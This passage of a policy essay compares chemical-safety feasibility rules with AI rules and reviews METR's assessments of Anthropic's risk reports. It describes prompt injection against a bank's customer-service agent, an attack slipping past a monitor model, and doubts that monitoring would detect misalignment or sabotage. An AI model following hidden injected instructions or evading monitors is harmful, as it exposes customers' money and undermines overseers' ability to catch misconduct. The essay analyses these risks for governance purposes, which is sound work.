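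Accidents fell a long way with no federal duty to study alternatives in force, but that doesn't show what the duty would have added. When EPA was making a similar argument in 2018, an advocacy group compared it to rejecting air bags because seat belts already save lives. EPA replied that its rules are a whole system of prevention rather than a single device, and that with fewer accidents there is less for a new rule to prevent. The second point is right, and it makes the break-even test harder to pass, but it leaves open what share of the remaining 81 accidents better studies might prevent.

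EPA also argues from the record of the riskier plants that would have to adopt a measure. It divides their 184 accidents from 2019 to 2023 by the 662 plants and concludes that about 72 percent had no accident. The true share is higher, because some plants had several. But a plant can enter this group by having an accident, so the group's record is hard to use as evidence for or against the rule. In 2023 the group had 35 of the 37 accidents in refining and chemicals. Its total fell by 30 percent from 2014, more slowly than elsewhere, which may also be because accidents can put plants in the group.

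Other groups' counts of chemical accidents are quite different. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a headline from an association of environmental journalists, reports that releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50 percent in recent years. Oil & Gas Watch cites a campaign coalition's count of about one chemical disaster every two days, more than twice EPA's total for 2023.

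Much of the gap comes from definitions. EPA counts an accident only if a listed substance escapes from a covered process and causes death, injury, significant damage or certain effects off the site. EPA checked a list of 75 incidents that Earthjustice had compiled from press reports and found that 42 either did not appear to involve a covered chemical or process or lacked enough detail to judge. Another 14 had no effects that required a report, which left at most 19. EPA's figures also exclude the 2013 fertiliser explosion at West, Texas, because the programme does not cover ammonium nitrate.

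EPA's narrower count is the better measure of whether a rule about listed substances worked. Someone who lives near a plant has reason to care about the wider counts too, and the narrower and wider counts can move in opposite directions.

### Contra Costa's record

Contra Costa County looks like a more promising place to find an effect because its ordinance is stronger and the county's engineers know each plant. The county also started with a very bad safety record after the accidents of the 1990s. *Applying Inherently Safer Systems* reports that one of them sent more than 1,200 people to a temporary clinic.

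Environmental and community groups told EPA in 2018 that accidents in the county had become fewer and less severe over the previous twenty years. They said that few accidents of any kind, and none of the most serious kind, had happened since the refinery accident that led the county to strengthen the wording of its rule. An industry association doubted that the evidence from either the county or New Jersey was reliable.

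If the groups meant the Chevron fire of 2012, their clean record covered about six years. If the county would have averaged one such disaster per decade without any ordinance, it would still have had a 55 percent chance of going six years without one. The longer decline since the 1990s is more impressive, but the county passed its ordinance after an unusually bad run, and such runs are likely to be followed by improvement whatever anyone does. The Chevron fire happened more than a decade after the county first required plants to adopt feasible safer systems.

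Any improvement would also be hard to credit to the studies in particular, because Contra Costa Health requires plants to investigate the root causes of every major accident and audits their whole safety programme. The plants themselves have changed too. One of the seven sites used to be a petroleum refinery and now makes renewable fuels, which may have altered its hazards more than any study did.

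The county's definition of a major accident includes events well short of a disaster, which eases the shortage of data a little, though seven sites will never produce many accidents. An accident can qualify if it releases a regulated substance and kills one person, puts three people in hospital for at least a day, causes $500,000 of damage or forms a flammable cloud of more than 5,000 pounds. It can also qualify through the county's warning scale.

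The annual reports of adopted measures could be more useful than the accident record. Plants label each entry by level and strategy, so an outsider could sort the whole list, which isn't possible with New Jersey's summary. Counting the entries that replaced a chemical or reduced its quantity would be a fair way to measure whether the ordinance is achieving its purpose.

### What "achieved little" can mean

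If "achieved little" means that the rules rarely led plants to remove a dangerous substance, New Jersey's figures mostly support it. Two of 85 plants removed one in the early reports and none did in the latest, and the state's recent examples are mainly equipment for detecting or controlling a release. An unknown number of plants have left the register, which could change that judgement, but it would take quite a few to make elimination a common result.

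Dozens of plants made changes after a study, and a leak detector that shuts a valve can save the life of someone standing nearby. But nobody has shown how many of those changes the studies caused. A company that had already budgeted for new detectors would report them the same way as one that thought of them during the review.

The evidence doesn't show that the rules failed to reduce accidents, or that they made people safer. New Jersey's record makes a very large effect unlikely, but we can't tell from it whether the rule prevents a quarter of accidents or none. We still know little about the rule's effect after nearly two decades of reviews in the state, and waiting for more accidents to learn more would be slow and harmful.

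Chemical stocks would give a quicker answer. New Jersey could list every plant registered in 2008, including those that have since left, and compare how much of each listed substance each held then and holds now. It could then make the same comparison for similar plants in neighbouring states that had no such rule. If New Jersey's stocks had fallen no faster than its neighbours', critics could fairly say that the studies had removed no hazards that would otherwise have remained. If they had fallen much faster, the rule would have had an effect that can't be seen in the count of 118 measures or the accident record.

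## Feasibility and cost clauses in AI rules

AI rules are too new to judge by their results. Some took effect in the past year or so and others start in 2027, so for now the evidence is mostly their wording. As with a chemical plant, the questions are what a firm must study, what it must adopt, who decides whether a safer option is feasible, and who can overrule that decision. The counterpart of the plant operator is either the developer, which builds an AI model, or the deployer, which uses it.

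### A bank's agent

Suppose a bank with a million customers builds a customer service agent on a language model bought from a developer. A broad version of the agent has one set of credentials that lets it access every account, change addresses, send payments and raise credit limits. A narrow version can access only the account of the customer it is serving, and the customer has to confirm each payment or change of address in the bank's app.

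The main danger is that an attacker hides instructions in a message or document and the agent follows them. One successful attack could reach every account through the broad agent, but only one account through the narrow agent. The narrow version is therefore inherently safer for customers' money, much as a one-ton cylinder is safer for a waterworks' neighbours than a 90-ton tank. The bank could instead keep the broad access and add a second model that monitors the first and blocks suspicious payments. That would be an add-on safeguard, because an attack that got past the monitor could still reach every account.

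### "Technically feasible" in the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act resembles the chemical hierarchy of measures more closely than any other AI rule discussed here. It applies to the provider of a "high-risk" system, the firm that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must eliminate or reduce those risks by design "in as far as technically feasible", control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

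The chemical rules all count economic factors when they define "feasible". Article 9 mentions only technical feasibility, so on a literal reading the bank could not refuse the narrow agent because of its cost. The bank also could not call the change technically infeasible, since banks already limit their employees' access to accounts. The Commission's original 2021 proposal was even stricter and required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible".

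Other phrases give the bank more discretion. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information, and a lawyer could argue that an expensive change is not reasonable. Providers may also seek "an appropriate balance" among their measures. The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but the drafters did not specify who judges it or how much risk is acceptable, and in practice the provider judges first.

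The bank might also argue that its monitor satisfies the duty, because Article 9 accepts "elimination or reduction" of a risk through design. Software has no obvious equivalent of the distinction between a chemical process and the wall around it, since the monitor and the permission limits are both code that the bank writes before launch. A regulator could answer that a monitor only controls a risk that the bank could have eliminated. The question will stay open until an authority or a court decides a case.

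Under a recital in the act's explanatory preamble, providers should document and explain the measures they choose, but the recital doesn't bind them as the articles do. National authorities will be able to order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, which gives them more power over a provider that refuses a measure than New Jersey has over a chemical plant that does so. Article 9 therefore belongs at "adopt if feasible", because the provider decides first and an authority can reverse that decision.

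That power will come later than lawmakers planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now start on December 2, 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into products regulated under other EU laws listed in the act start on August 2, 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards among the reasons for the delay. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard for the act, on quality management, in October 2026. They are still developing the rest.

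A provider that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply. The standards could also define "technically feasible" and "acceptable" in terms an inspector can check. Without them, each provider has to interpret the words for itself. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the delay for the opposite reason. She thinks the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that lawmakers postponed them without fixing this.

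### Limits that developers set for themselves

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one the bank buys. Developers of the most capable models can show how they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A signatory must write down in advance how it will decide whether a severe risk is acceptable. It must define tiers of risk, normally by what a model is capable of, then assess the model against them with a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then assess the risk again.

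Unlike the Code, a rule that requires only analysis never obliges a company to stop. Under the Code, a signatory may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable, but it also writes the criteria for acceptable risk. The chemical equivalent would be a rule that closed the bleach plant whenever its risk exceeded a figure the plant had chosen. Such a rule would restrain a company that chose a strict figure and publicly stood by it, but a company that expected trouble could choose a looser one.

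The Commission can question that choice. It can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model, and since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission has said that its enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. But an official who checks only whether a developer followed its own criteria will miss criteria that were too loose.

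California and New York also rely on documents that developers write. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but cannot use the law to block a model.

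SB 53 has no feasibility clause because it does not require a safer design, so developers have nothing to be excused from. A developer breaks the law by departing from its own framework, so a specific promise exposes it to more penalties than a vague one. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law does force developers to disclose some things they might prefer to hide. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill requires developers to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and protects employees who report certain risks.

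The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law sets no standards for what a framework must achieve. The group expects the state to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases unless someone outside a company has to verify the company's claims. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, contained a stronger duty. It would have required developers to implement "reasonable safeguards" and a way to shut a model down, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later.

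New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The legislature first banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, lists the act's starting date as January 1, 2027. More broadly, *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American bills and foreign rules repeatedly call for a safety framework, public disclosure and a risk assessment from developers.

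### Colorado's notices and the federal waiver

Colorado moved further away from requiring a study. Its 2024 AI act would have required deployers to use reasonable care against discrimination and assess the impact of high-risk systems, but the legislature replaced it before it took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates the change to May 14, 2026, and the new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

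The new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, for example on jobs, housing or loans. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes its main duties. Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses and known limits. Deployers must keep records and notify people before using the system. After an unfavourable decision, they must explain within 30 days what part the system played, and the person can then ask for a human to review the decision. These duties help people the system has treated badly, but they do not require the deployer to compare its system with a safer one.

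Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, firms get 60 days to correct a violation unless it is knowing or repeated. Enforcement may also start slowly. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended after Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier act. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still treated January 1 as the compliance date.

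Chemical operators usually call a safer alternative infeasible after studying it, but businesses in Colorado have raised feasibility before any firm has had to follow the rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, calls parts of the state's draft rules "operationally infeasible." He also objects that the state has published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. The request for an estimate is fair, since a regulator that expects firms to justify their costs should be able to estimate the costs it imposes. But a successful objection at this stage removes the duty for every firm, including those that could easily have complied.

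The US government's rule for its own agencies has the most explicit excuse for not complying. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, such as testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight. An agency that cannot meet them for a system must stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

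The officer may waive a practice if following it would increase risk overall or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Both grounds are similar to ones on Contra Costa's list, which accepts higher overall risk and a unit that could no longer operate as reasons. The officer must give written reasons based on the particular system and report the waiver to the budget office. But the officer works for the agency that wants to use the system, so the agency decides whether its own reasons are good enough. The practices are also mostly tests, safeguards and procedures, and an agency can complete them all without choosing a system that can do less damage.

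| Rule | Status on December 5, 2026 | Who judges first | Who can overrule | Nearest degree of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Starts December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | The provider | National authorities | Adopt if feasible |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | The developer, by its own criteria | The Commission, through the act | Analyse, and stop if the risk fails those criteria |
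| California SB 53 | In effect | The developer | Nobody, though the state can penalize a broken promise | Analyse |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | The developer | Nobody, with penalties as in California | Analyse |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Starts January 1, 2027 | The deployer | A human reviewer, for one person's decision | None for safer alternatives |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies' deadline passed in April 2026 | The agency | Its own chief AI officer grants waivers | Adopt set practices, unless waived |

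### Would any of them make the bank switch?

Most of these rules would not reach the choice between the two agents at all.

| Rule | When it would apply | What someone would write down | Must the bank switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | If the agent assesses creditworthiness | The bank records the risks, its measures and why the remaining risk is acceptable | Arguably yes, from December 2027 |
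| EU Code of Practice | To the model's developer, if it signed | The developer records its risk tiers and its decision to proceed | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE | To the model's developer, if large enough | The developer describes its thresholds and safeguards for catastrophes | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | If the agent influences decisions such as loans | The bank writes notices and explanations for customers | No |
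| Memorandum M-25-21 | If a federal agency ran a similar agent for high-impact decisions | The agency writes an impact assessment and any waiver | No, but it must stop if it neither follows the practices nor gets a waiver |

The law firm COBALT lists assessing creditworthiness among the uses that become subject to the high-risk rules in December 2027. The broad agent would probably qualify because it can raise credit limits. But the bank could hand that task back to its staff, and the agent would then probably fall outside Article 9 while keeping its access to every account. Chemical plants can similarly cut their stock below the federal threshold, but doing so at least removes some of the chemical, whereas the bank's change would leave in place the access that makes the agent dangerous.

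In Colorado, the bank could follow the law with either agent. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that a bank will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. A customer could therefore learn why the agent refused a loan, but would not learn that the same agent could be tricked into emptying the account.

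SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not address the problem because they deal with much larger disasters. Even a theft of $50 million would fall far below California's $1 billion threshold. The developer's framework might discuss cyberattacks in general, but the developer did not choose the agent's permissions and may not know what they are.

Other laws may put more pressure on the bank. American banks must generally refund unauthorized electronic payments that customers report promptly, so the bank would bear much of the loss from a theft. That gives it a financial reason to compare the two agents, even though no AI rule requires it to.

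### What the narrower agent costs

The bank's managers would probably object more to lost convenience than to the price of the software. In an invented example, customers make a million requests a year. The broad agent completes 90 percent of them. The narrow agent completes 70 percent because some customers never confirm a change in the app. Employees handle the rest at $6 each, so the narrow agent costs an extra $1.2 million a year in staff time, plus a one-time $50,000 for the new permissions.

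Suppose the broad agent also has a 1 in 200 chance each year of letting an attacker steal $50 million, and the narrow agent reduces that loss to almost nothing. The narrow agent then saves the bank an expected $250,000 a year. On these figures the bank can reasonably refuse to use it, because it costs nearly five times as much as it saves.

The refusal depends on the 20-point gap in completed requests. If the real gap were three points, the extra staff time would cost $180,000 a year and the narrow agent would be the better choice. The two options break even at a gap of about four points. The bank produces the figure for the gap, and can widen it by designing a clumsy confirmation screen or by counting every delayed request as a failure.

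This loss of capability is easier to check than most costs at a chemical plant. The bank could run both agents on the same 10,000 past requests in a copy of its system and count how many each completes. Testing the salt process properly would mean building at least a pilot plant. An outsider could repeat the bank's test if the bank provided access, so a refusal that cites lost capability without such a test deserves little credit.

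Claims about market position are much harder to check. The managers might add that a rival is about to launch a broad agent, and that 1 percent of customers will leave if their own agent is slower. At $300 a year per customer, the loss would be $3 million, more than twice the cost of the staff. Testing a copy of the system could not confirm that forecast, because it depends on what the rival does and how customers respond. A chemical company can make the same kind of claim, but most of the cost of a new process appears in invoices and engineering estimates that an accountant can compare with those of other plants.

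Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, face this problem in an extreme form. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). An auditor could confirm the delay, but to estimate its cost, the auditor would have to know which customers, employees and investors would have chosen differently if the model had arrived on time.

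Developers can also describe their market position as a national interest. If a developer says that a safeguard would let China catch up, its cost estimate includes a forecast about another country's industry and government. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei would combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and stronger security for models, so he does not treat competition with China as a reason to avoid regulation. But a developer that wanted to refuse a safeguard could cite the same concern, and a regulator would find it very difficult to test.

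Otherwise, the bank and the developer are in much the same position as the owner of the bleach plant. They hold the test results and incident logs, and they decide which risk is acceptable before anyone else considers the question. They also bear only part of the harm. The bank would refund stolen money, but it would not compensate customers for the hours they spend repairing the damage or for the effects of having their private records exposed. A developer whose model helped cause a billion-dollar disaster might be unable to pay for it.

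Changing software can be far cheaper than rebuilding a plant, which weakens one of the main arguments for leaving existing operations alone. The bank can narrow the agent's access in a few weeks, watch what happens, and restore it if customers suffer. EPA limited studies to new processes because change is easiest at the design stage. That reason hardly applies to permissions, though it applies better to the underlying model. A developer that finds a dangerous ability after months of training may have to choose between adding safeguards around the model and paying to train another.

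The same flexibility makes a study go out of date quickly. The bank could assess the narrow agent in January and let it send payments without confirmation in March. A chemical plant rarely changes that much between its five-yearly reviews. Article 9 deals with this by requiring regularly updated risk management throughout a system's life.

### Amodei's proposal for a government veto

Amodei wants the government to have the final decision on the most powerful models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines federal legislation built on mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and control over the general pace of progress. Stanton quotes the central power, which would let the government block both releases and internal training or use that "present an unacceptable risk to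 the public". Companies would have to complete an assessment whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally.

This differs from every duty on the chemical scale. Officials would decide whether the developer's own design was safe enough, and if they rejected it, the developer would have to find another. They would not choose a safer design or rule on whether one was feasible. The usual objection to government redesign, that an inspector doesn't know the plant, is therefore weaker here. Officials could still block a safe model by mistake, and Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. "Unacceptable" is as open to interpretation as "acceptable" in Article 9, and the proposal mainly changes who interprets it.

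Other developers' plans give outsiders less power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares a framework that Anthropic published in June with one from OpenAI. Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, while the evaluator in OpenAI's framework could not block one.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period before developers can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts its length at 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait avoids much of the argument over feasibility, because an inspector with access to the company's records can check the dates without deciding whether the wait was affordable. But someone would still have to define a "much more capable" model, and the company could do nothing useful for safety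 during the wait.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that the rules impose fixed costs "that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models. He adds that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

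This is partly right. If assessments and embedded evaluators cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, they would take 4 percent of revenue at a company that earns $500 million and 0.04 percent at one that earns $50 billion. A company just above the size limit would have good reason to complain. Whether a startup would pay anything depends on where Congress sets the limit.

Anthropic's June framework set the threshold high. According to Quartz (2026), it covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. It would not cover the bank's agent unless the bank became a major AI developer. In October, Sacks criticized a bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that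 some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

Sacks has a point about any limit based on computing alone, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed limit will cover more companies each year. A revenue test would exempt most of them, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and modify. Congress could meet Sacks's objection with a narrow law, but it would have to accept that gap or close it another way.

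Capture can also happen through rules that slow development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. If every developer has to wait, the leader may keep its lead. On the other hand, a required wait before using a much stronger model for research most holds back the company that has the strongest model. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to examine the details, especially the thresholds and who appoints the evaluators, but it doesn't show that the government should lack the power to stop a dangerous model. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

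*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability, under which companies would pay for the harm their products cause but would not need approval in advance. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's reply that the country needs both. Under Amodei's plan, companies would remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with the new law. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it does not give companies strong enough incentives by itself.

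Liability works fairly well for the bank. The bank could pay for a $50 million theft, so it has a reason to choose the narrow agent when that costs less overall, even if no official inspects the agent's permissions. Liability works much less well for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, as with a chemical company. A power to stop training or release makes more sense for such disasters, which is also a reason to limit that power to the few companies that could cause them.

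Congress has not enacted the plan. The leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, and VandeHei and Allen reported on December 2 that no new laws had followed. Democrats will take control of both houses in January and have promised legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

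## Benchmarks, reviewers and paperwork in AI rules

A developer that wants to call a new AI model safe has to compare it with something, as the bleach plant did. Under the EU Code of Practice, it can use an earlier model whose risk it has already judged acceptable. Several companies also allow themselves to compare a new model with what rivals already offer and count only its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what other available models or tools already allow.

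### Comparing a model with an earlier one

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out when a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer". The developer first needs a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

- It reached the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office.
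- The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. For anyone else's, the developer needs everything a full assessment would require, including the parameters, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risk is unacceptable.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference separately for each type of risk. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on the relevant quick tests, though the developer may disregard small gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen and know of no difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. It must allow a wide margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison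 in its report to the AI Office.

A model that passes gets less outside scrutiny. Its developer does not have to bring in independent evaluators before release or give outside researchers free access afterwards. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a guide to the EU's AI law, the developer also does not have to publish a summary of its report. The developer must still do its own assessment of the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

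The provision has a sensible purpose. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models at once, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company has shown that Opus, the most capable of the three, is safe, and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, a second round of outside tests on Sonnet would probably reveal little.

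The provision is weaker where it accepts old models as references. A model from before July 2025 qualifies as a reference even if nobody assessed it under the Code, much as an operator can treat its existing plant as the standard. This weakness matters less each year, because newer models tend to outscore the old ones and so fail the comparison.

Small increases could also add up. Suppose a developer tests how much its models help with biological weapons. The reference model scores 40 out of 100, and the developer treats an increase of 2 points as negligible. The next model scores 42 and becomes the reference for one that scores 44. After ten such releases the score is 60, although no model scored more than 2 points above its reference.

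The Code may not allow such a chain. A recent reference model must have completed the "full" assessment, which includes the steps that exempted models skip. On a strict reading, an exempted model cannot serve as the next reference, so each new model must be compared with a fully tested one. The drafters did not say this outright, so the AI Office should confirm it. The Code also requires fixed risk tiers based on measurable abilities. If the developer had set a tier at 50 points, the fifth new model would reach it, however little it improved on the fourth.

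### Comparing a model with a rival's

The companies' own frameworks are looser than the Code. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, lists the versions current in late 2025. The table gives the relevant clauses from that year's frameworks.

| Company | How other developers or tools can affect its decision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with similarly dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards | It must confirm this rigorously, find no meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
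| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones | It must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind | Its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | None specific to this case |
| Meta | Its highest risk level covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Meta judges what existing tools already make possible |

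These clauses can let total risk rise even when each company compares its model honestly. In the invented example below, risk is the yearly chance, per thousand, that a model helps someone cause a disaster. The last two columns give the total under two assumptions about the attackers.

| Step | Total if each model attracts its own attackers | Total if every attacker uses the weakest model |
|---|---|---|
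| Company A sells a model with a risk of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Company B releases a similar model with weaker safeguards and a risk of 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Company A relaxes its safeguards, raising its risk to 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Company C releases a model with a risk of 4 | 11 | 4 |

Only Company B's release raised the risk level of the riskiest model available in the world. Company A's model stayed safer than B's, as OpenAI's clause would require, and Company C's matched B's. But if each model attracts its own attackers, the total risk more than doubles after B's release.

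The last column contains the best defence of these clauses. If an attacker can already use B's model, A's stricter safeguards stop nobody and only inconvenience honest customers. The same reasoning appears in the Code's rules on theft, which exempt a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

But the defence works only for deliberate misuse, and only if the rival's model is as easy to obtain and use. It does not cover malfunctions. If A's agent breaks into a company's computers without anyone asking it to, it does not help the victim that B's agent might have done the same. A's model adds to the total risk, just as a second bleach plant adds to a town's danger even if it is no worse than the first.

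The main evidence that this failure will recur is the wording of the clauses, but Anthropic's policy has since moved in the same direction. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a criticism by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the third version of the policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and argues that Anthropic can raise industry standards far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. That may be true, but a company that has to stay at the frontier has a constant reason to judge its safeguards by what its rivals do.

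### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes long reports on the risks of its models and has let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, review parts of those reports. These reviews are the closest thing in AI to the county's audit of Chevron, although METR, unlike the county, has no legal power and publishes its doubts.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on it, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that a gap in a classifier, an automatic filter, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company's best tests of whether models can automate AI research had become so easy that they no longer distinguished strong models from one another.

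*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relies entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

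The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

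The reviewers were reassured mostly by the small size of the hazard, which in chemical safety is usually better than relying on an alarm. But a plant's stock of chlorine stays small unless the owner buys more, while Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. So the reassurance will weaken with each new model, and Anthropic will have to rely more on the methods the reviewers doubted.

METR published three other reviews of Anthropic's work in 2026. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but relied partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. A few weeks without a major incident are weak evidence about rare disasters, for the same reason that ten years of accident records are. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR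 issued an updated review that took into account the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

By November the reviewers had much better access. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

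| Review in 2026 | What METR examined | Agreed that risk was low? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, with some private evidence | Yes, very low | Part of the reassurance came from a short record of public use |
| May | February report, on automated research | It faulted the support for the conclusion | The argument was not adequate |
| October | August report, on misalignment, from the internal text alone | Yes, as a best guess | The methods might miss a higher risk |
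| November | August report, on automated research, with extensive internal data | Yes | The models may have crossed a warning threshold |

Better access created a different problem. On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on points where experts might disagree.

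In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that the accounting profession would generally consider an auditor conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

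His objection about authority is the strongest. In September, Amodei promised embedded evaluators access similar to that of employees and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. His objection about independence is also fair, but METR's published reviews don't look like the work of a captured auditor. METR told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, whereas the county accepted Chevron's checklist without mentioning corrosion.

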